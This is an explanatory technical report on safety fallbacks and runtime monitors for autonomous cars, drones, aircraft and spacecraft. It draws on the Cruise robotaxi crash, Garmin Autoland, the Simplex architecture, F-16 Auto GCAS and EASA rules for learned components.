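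The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated phantom braking in 695,000 Tesla cars from February 2022 to June 2026. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records about 25,900 reports, but no crashes or injuries. The agency closed the case because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). When NHTSA investigated false emergency braking in Daimler trucks, it counted only 347 reports but 24 crashes. How serious a false alarm is therefore depends on the vehicle and the traffic around it. These vehicles also had drivers who could overrule the brakes, whereas a driverless car has no driver to do so.

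A false alarm can slow a car a lot even when the braking is gentle. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a false alarm by the total speed the car would lose. In one recorded scene, an object that wasn't there called for braking of only 1.46 m/s², but it persisted so long that the car would have lost 17.5 m/s. In the same scene, the software missed a real car directly ahead. Avoiding that car by braking would have taken at least 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change would also have worked.

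Too much caution can also leave a car with nowhere to go, a problem that researchers call freezing. If a pedestrian on each side of a 10-metre-wide street could step out at 2 m/s, the places they could reach within 2.5 seconds cover the whole width of the street. A car that has to avoid all of those places can't plan a way through, even if both people are waiting for a bus. RSS avoids this on fast roads by assuming that people on the pavement stay there. Stopping can also cause harm, as the San Francisco power failure showed.

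Developers can remove some of this caution without adding risk if they set a separate limit for each situation. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise an AI driving model could tolerate. A single limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of the six driving scenarios.

### Experiments with hidden hazards

Cautious driving doesn't always prevent collisions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) ran the open-source driving software Autoware through one test 273 times. Seven runs ended in a crash and the software failed the test, even though 245 of the 266 runs without a collision were "ultra-conservative" by one measure.

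The timing of a car's slowdown can matter as much as how much it slows down. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 15 m/s as its view shrank from 50 to 15 metres. They tested three versions of its planning software, both with a stationary vehicle behind the crest and with a clear road.

The version that considered only visible traffic could not stop in time for the hidden vehicle. The second version had a safety filter that took over when a hidden vehicle could become impossible to avoid. It stopped just in time, but when the road was clear it still braked hard, then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The proposed version slowed down early and smoothly. It plans for the most likely case, that the road is clear, but only considers plans that still let it stop if something appears. The guarantee that it can stop assumes perfect perception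 of everything in view, and the experiment covered only one lane and one hill.

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on a larger scale in *OnCue*. They inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recordings of real traffic, controlled when each became visible, and searched up to 1,316 possible manoeuvres for one that would avoid a collision. In the tests below, they found a safe manoeuvre only if the car could have detected the hazard earlier. The distances show how far each planner drove in four seconds with the hazard removed.

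| Planner | Collisions with pedestrians | Distance in pedestrian tests | Collisions with vehicles | Distance in vehicle tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to visible traffic | 100% | 41 m | 100% | 63 m |
| Drives more slowly | 12% | 24 m | 11% | 37 m |
| Allows for hidden hazards | 24% | 17 m | 16% | 49 m |

Both cautious planners avoided most collisions but drove much less far. Allowing for hidden hazards helped in the vehicle tests, where the car drove a third farther than with the slower planner and had only a few more collisions. In the pedestrian tests, it drove less far than with the slower planner and had more collisions. These figures make slow driving look better than it is, because some of the pedestrians stepped out only when the car reached a certain position and speed, so a slow car might never meet them. When Ma and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the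 hazard appeared and the car dealt with it properly, neither planner succeeded in more than 10% of pedestrian tests.

A low collision rate can also hide risky driving. A conventional planner's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59% to 5.5% when it had three seconds of warning instead of one, but a planner that had learned to drive from data collided more often when it had the longer warning. With only one second of warning, it had often avoided the cyclist by getting past first.

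The researchers then retrained this planner, partly on examples of safe manoeuvres. In 484 new tests where the car could still avoid the hazard after it appeared, the retrained planner collided in 24%, compared with 78% for a version retrained only on ordinary driving. It also drove 18% less far when there was no hazard. Slower driving does not explain the whole improvement, because collisions still fell from 77% to 42% in tests where the planner drove at least as far as the comparison version. But contact with other road users rose from 0.4% to 4.6% of tests. Some of that increase may have occurred because the simulation used recorded traffic, which could not brake or swerve to avoid the car.

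## What is the fallback when switching off is dangerous?

A driverless car that cannot identify what lies ahead usually slows down or stops, which helps only if it is safer stopped than moving. A chemical plant can cut the current to a shut-off valve and reach its safe state within seconds. A driverless car that cut all its power at 30 m/s in the fast lane of a motorway would lose its steering and most of its braking while still rolling. Even if it braked normally and stopped in about eight seconds, it would be standing in the path of traffic travelling at 30 m/s. A small drone whose motors stop at 120 metres hits the ground about five seconds later, and an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

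### Staying in control after a fault

A plant's shut-off valve is fail-safe because it closes if its power fails. A fail-operational system instead keeps performing its function after a fault. Graceful degradation means the system keeps its most important functions but performs them less well, like a car that drives at half speed after losing a camera. Driverless cars can combine fail-operational design with graceful degradation, because after a fault they may need to steer and brake for only a minute or two.

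| Function | Backup in an ordinary car | Backup in a driverless car | What remains after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | The driver's foot pushes fluid through two separate circuits | A second powered unit that can build up brake pressure | Enough braking for a controlled stop |
| Steering | The driver turns the wheels through the steering column | A motor with two sets of windings and electronics | About half the steering force |
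| Power | The driver's muscles work the brakes and steering | Two supplies, with a switch that isolates a short circuit | A few minutes of electricity |
| Computing | The driver | A second computer with enough working sensors to reach a stop | A short, slow route |

Computing is the hardest of these to back up. If two computers give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Designers can add a third computer and use the majority answer. They can also build each computer as a pair of units that check each other and shut down when they disagree, leaving another pair to take over. Airbus uses such pairs in the flight controls of the A320. Neither arrangement helps if every computer runs the same faulty program.

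The amount of redundancy a vehicle needs depends on how long its fallback lasts. Suppose a car has two independent braking units, each of which fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If one fails and the car takes two minutes to reach a safe place, the chance that the other fails in that time is 1 in 300,000. If an airliner three hours from land loses one of two equally reliable units of a vital system, the chance that the other fails before it reaches land is about 1 in 3,300. Aircraft designers therefore often fit more than two units.

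This calculation assumes that the backup was working when the main unit failed. A fault in a backup that rarely acts can go unnoticed, as it can in a plant's shut-off valve. If the car tests its backup brakes only at the start of each 10-hour shift, the chance that they have already failed averages 1 in 2,000 over the shift. That is 150 times the chance that they fail during the two-minute fallback.

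### Where a car should stop

A car in trouble would ideally continue to a safe place, such as a car park. The next best option is usually to pull over onto the shoulder, and the last is to stop in its lane. Each option carries a risk on the way and a risk while the car waits for help. The following invented figures for a motorway give the number of collisions in 10,000 fallbacks, written as collisions on the way plus collisions while waiting.

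| Option | After losing one of two computers | After losing the sensors that face the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Drive 3 km to a service area | 2 + 0 = 2 | 60 + 0 = 60 |
| Pull over onto the shoulder | 1 + 5 = 6 | 30 + 5 = 35 |
| Stop in the lane | 1 + 20 = 21 | 1 + 20 = 21 |

The usual order holds when the car has lost a computer but can still detect everything around it, and reverses when the car cannot detect what is beside it. Stopping in the lane is far less dangerous on a quiet street at 30 km/h, but the car may still block an ambulance, as stalled Waymo cars did in San Francisco. If the battery has started to burn, the nearest stop is the better choice unless the car is in a tunnel.

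### The UN's draft rules

The United Nations' draft Regulation No. 185, on the approval of automated driving systems, calls the end point of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition". This is more accurate than the industry's usual term, "minimal risk condition", because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

UN vehicle regulators adopted the text in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations sent it to the countries in the underlying agreement on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted under that agreement unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

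The draft sets out when a car must fall back to a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under guidance proposed for the regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) adds that a car that has left its operational design domain must aim for a safe location and obey traffic rules on the way. SAE rejects a lower standard for systems designed without a fallback user.

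This freedom fits the regulation's general approach, which relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. As part of that monitoring, manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. But as SAE's *ADS* (2026) explains, that requirement does not cover a car that reaches one in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. Stopping across the exit of a fire station could therefore count as a successful fallback.

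Regulators are still working on these provisions. In an autumn 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK raises open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk, and what a manufacturer must do after a car reaches one. In another, four countries and a European road-safety group propose that the car fall back by itself if its user is not suitably engaged when the handover period ends.

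Rules can be stricter when the setting is simpler. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. Such a car must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it recognises that it is damaged, and it may leave that condition if a driver takes over. In one test, the parked car must not set off when an object representing the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect is close to it. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi on a public street set off with a person underneath it.

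### The Cruise crash

Cruise was the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM). After the crash, it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and filed the firm's report with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes in an appendix. Koopman combined the report and appendix into a single timeline.

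At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at 21.7 mph (35 km/h), without braking first, and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had started braking at that moment, but it sent no braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact. It hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

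| Seconds after the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hit the woman, but the software classified the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car set off again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spun because her body resisted the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software responded to the wheel slip and began to slow the car |
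| 8.8 | The car came to its final stop, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The car drove on because its software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. It stopped the car because a wheel was slipping, without recognising that anyone was trapped. If it had not stopped then, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

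Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448. The car was already pulling over when staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected, within five seconds of the impact. One of them later described having seen "ped flung onto hood of AV".

### What Cruise told the authorities

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman. The report in Cruise's filing found that more than 100 employees knew before the company briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California DMV. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video fully and clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV said it learned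 of the dragging from another agency.

Cruise discussed the dragging that day with the city's police, fire and transportation departments. But it left the dragging out of the video it gave journalists and out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Cruise kept its driverless cars on California's roads for three weeks, until the DMV suspended its permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and the company later cut 24% of its workforce.

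Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed none of the regulators who had attended the meetings. Stanford CIS noted that the report omits GM's internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. This is a good reason to be cautious about the finding on intent, but it gives much less reason to doubt the facts that count against the company.

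### A hazard analysis for the fallback

Developers can easily treat pulling over as the answer to a hazard and stop their analysis there. But pulling over is itself a manoeuvre, and it can injure someone. Engineers can examine it as they would any other action of the car, by asking how it could go wrong:

- The car pulls over when it should stay still, for instance with a person underneath it.
- The car stays still when it should move, for instance on a level crossing.
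- The car moves too early, before a remote agent has seen the scene.
- The car stops too soon, with its rear end still in the traffic lane.

Each fallback needs its own evidence, because fallbacks often begin in conditions that are rare in ordinary driving. A collision can damage sensors, and a person lying against the bumper may be too close for them to detect. In San Francisco, the robotaxi's own body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors at the moment of impact. A high detection rate over millions of ordinary miles would have provided little evidence about detection in this situation. Under the York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, developers define and validate a "minimum risk strategy" for operation outside the system's operating domain, then demonstrate that the system satisfies it.

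Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised earlier cases in which they blocked traffic. Waiting will block some lanes, and remote staff could take a long time to reply in a citywide emergency. Still, collisions are rare, and driving over a trapped person is much worse than a traffic jam, so staying put is the better default after a collision, with explicit exceptions for places such as level crossings.

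### When an aircraft loses its link

An uncrewed aircraft cannot stop in its lane when it loses the radio link to its pilot. It needs a plan that the pilot loaded before take-off. Details vary between aircraft, but a typical procedure works as follows:

1. The aircraft starts a timer when the signal disappears. Brief interruptions are common, so it might wait 10 seconds before treating the link as lost.
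2. It circles or climbs to try to recover the signal. With a ground antenna 10 metres high, the radio horizon is about 54 km away for an aircraft at 100 metres and about 95 km away for one at 400 metres.
3. If it carries a transponder, it can send a code that identifies a lost link, which is 7400 in the United States. The pilot contacts air traffic control and explains what the aircraft will do next.
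4. If the link has not returned after a set time, the aircraft follows its pre-planned route to a landing site. The pilot can take over again if the signal comes back.
5. It lands automatically. If it cannot reach a landing site, it ends the flight over a place chosen in advance because people are unlikely to be there.

The aircraft must always keep enough energy in reserve for this plan. Suppose a battery-powered drone is 6 km from home, flies at 15 m/s, circles for two minutes and takes one minute to land. It needs enough energy for 580 seconds of flight. A 5 m/s headwind raises that to 780 seconds. With only the smaller reserve, the drone would come down about 1.4 km short of home in that wind, perhaps over houses.

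The plan can also become outdated during the flight. If a rescue helicopter has arrived on the return route since take-off, rules for sharing the airspace have to keep it and the drone apart. Radio jamming can block satellite navigation as well as the control link, so the drone may need a way to land or end the flight without knowing exactly where it is.

### Containment in the European SORA method

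European aviation authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the simplest set of rules. The operator marks out an operational volume, which contains the planned flight and a margin for recovering from problems. A ground risk buffer surrounds this volume, and the drone should come down there if recovery fails. A containment requirement protects people beyond these areas.

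Version 2.0 of the method has a basic requirement that no probable failure of the drone, or of an external system it depends on, can take the drone outside the operational volume. Stricter rules apply in some cases, such as when a crowd is nearby. The probability of leaving the volume must then be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer. An operator could hardly meet that last condition by relying on the autopilot to end the flight, since a faulty autopilot may be what sent the drone off course. A separate device that can cut the motors avoids this problem. Version 2.5 grades the requirement as low, medium or high, depending on the drone and the surrounding area.

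Under a simple rule, the buffer is at least as wide as the drone's height. Suppose a drone is flying at 20 m/s at a height of 120 metres, and its motors stop one second after it crosses the boundary. It travels 20 metres before the motors stop and, ignoring air resistance, another 99 metres as it falls. It lands 119 metres out, just inside a 120-metre buffer. At 30 m/s it would land about 178 metres out, beyond the buffer.

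A parachute softens the impact but can make containment harder. If the drone sinks at 5 m/s in a wind of 10 m/s, it drifts 240 metres on the way down, twice the width of the buffer. An operator who adds a parachute to protect people on the ground may therefore need a much larger empty area.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland lands certain small aircraft when the pilot cannot, since cutting the motors is not an option with passengers on board. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). It chooses a suitable airport, flies there and broadcasts by radio what it will do. It then lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

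AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that the system was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed it safely.

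Both pilots were conscious and could have taken over. The operator said they left Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They also could not use its emergency functions separately. They monitored it and were ready to fly manually if it malfunctioned.

Autoland's radio messages nevertheless reported "pilot incapacitation", which the system had wrongly inferred from the cabin pressure. The mistake did little harm here because the tower cleared the King Air to use any runway and held other traffic. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the Federal Aviation Administration saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, so the tower had little information beyond Autoland's messages.

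One successful landing shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but not how often it will. The aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without cabin pressurization, which suggests that nothing else essential had failed. A landing after an engine failure or with a faulty sensor would be a different test.

### Spacecraft safe modes

Unlike a car or an aircraft, a spacecraft between planets can usually coast for months without hitting anything. When its computer detects a serious fault, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It switches off its scientific instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its equipment warm and points an antenna at Earth. Then it waits for engineers to work out what went wrong.

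The fault may be in the radio itself, so many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which makes them try other receivers or antennas if no command arrives for a set number of days. Voyager 2 also automatically realigns its antenna with Earth several times a year. In July 2023, a mistaken command turned the antenna two degrees away from Earth. NASA got a correction through in early August, but the realignment due in October would have fixed the error anyway.

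Safe mode can be the wrong response during an engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit. If the engine stops early, the craft may fly past the planet, and it cannot come back for another attempt. Engineers therefore restrict safe mode for those minutes and have backup equipment continue the burn, which makes the spacecraft fail-operational during the burn and fail-safe before and after it.

Preparing for a long loss of contact can be risky. NASA's twin STEREO spacecraft, which observed the Sun, each had a timer that reset the craft after three days without a command. Both were going to pass behind the Sun and be out of contact for months, so NASA tested the reset on STEREO-B in October 2014. The craft restarted, but a faulty motion sensor then indicated a rotation that was not happening. The craft probably tried to correct it and set itself spinning. NASA heard nothing for 22 months,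 briefly regained contact in 2016 and gave up the search in 2018. STEREO-A was out of contact for more than three months in 2015 and then returned to work.

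## Can a simple monitor make an unverifiable controller safe?

A fallback helps only if something starts it in time. If a neural network flies the aircraft, engineers can hardly rely on the network to start the fallback, because they would have to show that it recognises its own mistakes. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the usual ways of checking aircraft software do not help much. Engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour back to written requirements, as they can with a plant's safety trip. They also normally test until they have exercised all of the code, but every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

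Developers still want to use such networks because they can perform very well. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on three years of research, describes the networks' great potential for flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them. One way around this problem is to verify a smaller component that can overrule the network, instead of the network itself.

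### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out this idea in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". For example, a programmer might write a fast but complicated sorting program, and a short second program that checks that the result is in order and contains the same items as before. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slower method that has been proven correct sorts the list instead, so the final list is always right even when the fast program fails.

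A moving machine is harder to protect, because a wrong command may have done its damage before anyone can check the result. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe. It works like this:

1. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A runtime monitor compares the machine's state, such as its position and speed, with the recoverable region. This is the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe.
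3. If the machine will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the untrusted controller does until then, a switch lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup.
5. The backup keeps control until the machine is well inside the recoverable region again.

Crenshaw (2008), one of Sha's doctoral students, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the untrusted controller. They also have to make sure the untrusted controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory or use up the computing time the monitor needs.

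A chemical plant's independent trip system follows the same principle as Simplex, but it usually shuts the process down until someone resets it, whereas a Simplex backup can keep an aircraft flying and later return control to the main controller.

The standards body ASTM turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269. The 2017 edition covered uncrewed aircraft, and the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, extends it to aircraft systems in general. The standard offers "run-time assurance" as an alternative to design-stage assurance for functions that are too complex to verify or were not developed to aerospace standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who included staff from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explained the reasoning behind the revision and the related design practices.

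Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the standard to learned components. The company argues that the component may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture keeps this behavior from affecting safety. This is true only if the monitor acts early enough.

### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a drone must not cross the edge of its permitted area. It flies straight towards the edge at 12 m/s. The backup can brake at 3 m/s², but braking starts 0.4 seconds after the command, and the monitor checks the drone's position every 0.1 seconds. The drone needs:

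- 12² ÷ (2 × 3) = 24 metres to brake
- 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 metres for the delay
- 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 metres for the time between checks

The total is 30 metres, so the threshold at which the monitor hands control to the backup must be at least 30 metres from the edge. The last 1.2 metres are needed because the drone can cross that threshold just after a check and be about 28.8 metres from the edge by the next one, which is just enough.

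This calculation assumes that the drone keeps a steady speed until it starts to brake. If the untrusted controller is accelerating the drone at 3 m/s² throughout the half-second, the drone reaches 13.5 m/s and needs about 37 metres to stop. At a steady 12 m/s, a tailwind that reduces braking to 2 m/s² would raise the distance to 42 metres. In either case, a monitor set at 30 metres would follow its rule correctly, but the drone would still cross the edge.

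The designers therefore have to choose the worst conditions they will allow for. A cautious choice makes the guarantee stronger but keeps the drone out of airspace it could usually fly in safely. The designers can recover some of that airspace by adjusting the rule to the drone's speed. At 6 m/s, with the original braking and delays, the drone needs only 9 metres.

### Reachable sets and barrier functions

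Designers can map the drone's recoverable region by working out the distance for every speed. Reachability analysis does the same for more complicated machines. A computer calculates every state the machine could reach before the backup takes effect, given any command from the untrusted controller and any disturbance within stated limits. If any of those states lies outside the recoverable region, the monitor switches to the backup.

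The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of quantities that describe the machine. The drone needs two, distance and speed. With 100 values for each, the computer has 10,000 states to examine. For an aircraft that needs six quantities, it has a trillion. Engineers usually have to simplify the model or approximate the region, and any resulting error should make the region too small rather than too large.

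Control barrier functions limit commands gradually instead of switching all at once. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. They then allow only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never falls below zero.

For the drone, leaving out the delays, h can be the distance to the edge minus the braking distance. At 12 m/s, with α set at 0.5 per second, the rule gives these limits:

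| Distance to the edge | h | What the controller may command |
|---|---|---|
| 54 m | 30 m | Acceleration of up to 0.75 m/s² |
| 44 m | 20 m | Braking of at least 0.5 m/s² |
| 24 m | 0 m | Braking at the full 3 m/s² |

A safety filter built on this rule leaves the untrusted controller's command unchanged if it is within the limit, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command within the limit. Gradual limits avoid some of the jerkiness of a filter that intervenes only at the last moment, like the late filter in the hill-crest simulations by Nyberg and colleagues.

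Finding a suitable h is the hard part. It has to account for how hard the machine can brake or turn, because the backup can't help in a region where no safe maneuver is left. Researchers sometimes train a neural network to represent h, but then someone has to verify that network.

Engineers can also let a conventional program correct every plan that a network proposes. In 2025, a Stanford-led team reported testing this approach on Astrobee, a robot that flies around inside the International Space Station. The network suggested a route, and an optimisation program then adjusted it until it met the safety limits. Starting from the network's suggestion cut the number of steps the program needed by 60% when the robot also had to rotate, and by 50% when there were obstacles like those in the network's training. A poor suggestion would mainly waste computing time, because the optimisation program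 was responsible for the safety limits. The test is weaker evidence about networks that have to react within milliseconds, when there may be no time to correct a plan.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Years of evidence come from fighter jets in service, although the unverifiable controller in them is the pilot. Flying a working aircraft into the ground is the most common cause of aircraft losses and deaths in fighters, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. Pilots do it when they are distracted or disoriented, or when they pass out in a hard turn.

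The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a stored terrain map to compare the path a recovery would take with the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected positions. It starts the recovery at the last instant. An F-16 rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at about 5 g. Asia Times reports that the system returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude. The pilot can override the system.

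Acting so late keeps unnecessary activations down. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore put the system's three aims in a strict order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

A hypothetical dive shows how much timing matters. A jet descending at 30 degrees and 250 m/s loses 125 metres every second. If it takes one second to roll level and then loses about 210 metres while pulling up at 5 g, the recovery has to start about 335 metres above the ground. A system that acted five seconds earlier would take over at 960 metres, where a pilot may be flying normally. By 335 metres, a pilot who is awake and paying attention will almost always have pulled up.

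Flight tests ended in the autumn of 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. One was a student who lost consciousness and whose aircraft went into a steep dive. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later counted 10 pilots and 9 F-16s saved, in figures reproduced by Defence Blog. The Air Force had expected the system to save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the fleet's entire remaining life, according to DefenceTalk. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that F-16s still carried it in March 2026.

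The count is strong evidence that the system prevents deaths, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the crashes it should have prevented but didn't. The hazard is also unusually easy to monitor, because mountains don't move and are already mapped. One manoeuvre is right in nearly every case, and it needs to work for only a few seconds before the pilot, if conscious, can resume flying.

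### Shared sensors

A monitor protects against the untrusted controller's mistakes, but it may make the same ones if both use the same sensors. Suppose the drone's satellite navigation places it 10 metres farther from the edge than it really is. The controller flies too far because it has the wrong position, and for the same reason the monitor acts when the drone is 20 metres from the edge instead of 30. In the worst case, the drone stops 10 metres outside its permitted area.

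As with a plant's voting sensors, even a few shared errors can cancel most of a monitor's benefit. If the controller heads dangerously towards the edge once in 100 hours, and the monitor independently fails 1 time in 1,000, the drone crosses the edge about once in 100,000 hours. But if 2% of these dangerous approaches result from position errors that also mislead the monitor, it crosses about once in 5,000 hours. Making the monitor's software perfect would hardly change that figure, but a second way of measuring position would help much more if it fails for different reasons.

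Training can also make the controller depend on the monitor. If a network learns to fly with the monitor already in place, it may never experience the consequences of flying too fast near the edge, because the backup always stops it. The developers may have used a network that flew more carefully to estimate how often the monitor would have to act, so they need to measure this again with the final network and monitor together.

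### Choosing the right backup

Braking is a good backup for the drone in empty air, but a bad one if another aircraft is approaching from behind or the battery is too low to hover. A Simplex monitor whose only backup was pulling over would not have helped the woman trapped under Cruise's robotaxi.

The backup must also work from the state in which it takes over. Its designers may have tested it only from level flight, but the untrusted controller can leave the drone tilted at 60 degrees and falling. They can verify the backup for such states, or have the monitor switch earlier when the drone tilts steeply.

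Adding more backups can create conflicts between them. A geofence, the software that keeps a drone inside its area, may require it to stop while the collision-avoidance system requires it to climb away. Designers need to set a fixed order of priority, which Uber's and Volvo's braking systems lacked, and verify the backups together as well as separately.

### Hazards that are hard to measure

Sensors can measure the drone's distance from a boundary, but they can't measure whether a pedestrian standing at the kerb is about to cross or waiting for a friend. The untrusted controller may infer this from the person's posture and gaze, but a monitor that did the same would need its own neural network, which would be as hard to verify as the controller's.

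The monitor can use distance alone and ignore people's intentions. If it makes the car brake whenever anyone stands within two metres of its path, the car will stop constantly on a busy street. If it acts only once a person has stepped into the road, the rule is simple to verify, but the car may have too little distance to stop. RSS eases this problem by assuming limits on other people's behaviour, but only while everyone stays within them.

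Volvo's simulations of how its factory braking system would have performed in the Tempe crash suggest that a simple monitor can still be useful on the road. It can prevent some of the untrusted controller's worst mistakes without fully understanding the scene.

A simple monitor can't support a claim about hazards that nobody has expressed as a condition for it to check. For example, a car can keep a safe distance from every object and still follow directions from the wrong police officer. For these hazards, the assurance case has to rely on evidence about the learned component itself, and aviation authorities are now working out what that evidence should be.

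### Aviation rules for learned components

In Europe, EASA bases its approach on how much the human user still does. EASA (2026) defines the levels below, along with a Level 0 for systems with no link to decisions.

| Level | What the AI does | Where EASA has addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps people gather information, analyse it or decide | Proposed rules, November 2025 |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Proposed rules, November 2025 |
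| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Draft guidance, June 2026 |

The proposed rules set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual fields of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

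Only the draft guidance therefore covers an aircraft that flies itself without supervision. EASA says Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

EASA does not currently allow certified systems to keep learning in service. It says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that developers must train the system offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. This makes the evidence easier to interpret, because engineers have tested the same network that flies.

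The main industry standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is narrower. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, have been developing it jointly. Its first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only networks that stay fixed after training. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft but leaves out information security and human factors.

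It also excludes networks whose errors could directly cause a fatal crash. Aviation grades components from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The first edition goes only as high as level C, which covers errors that could significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload.

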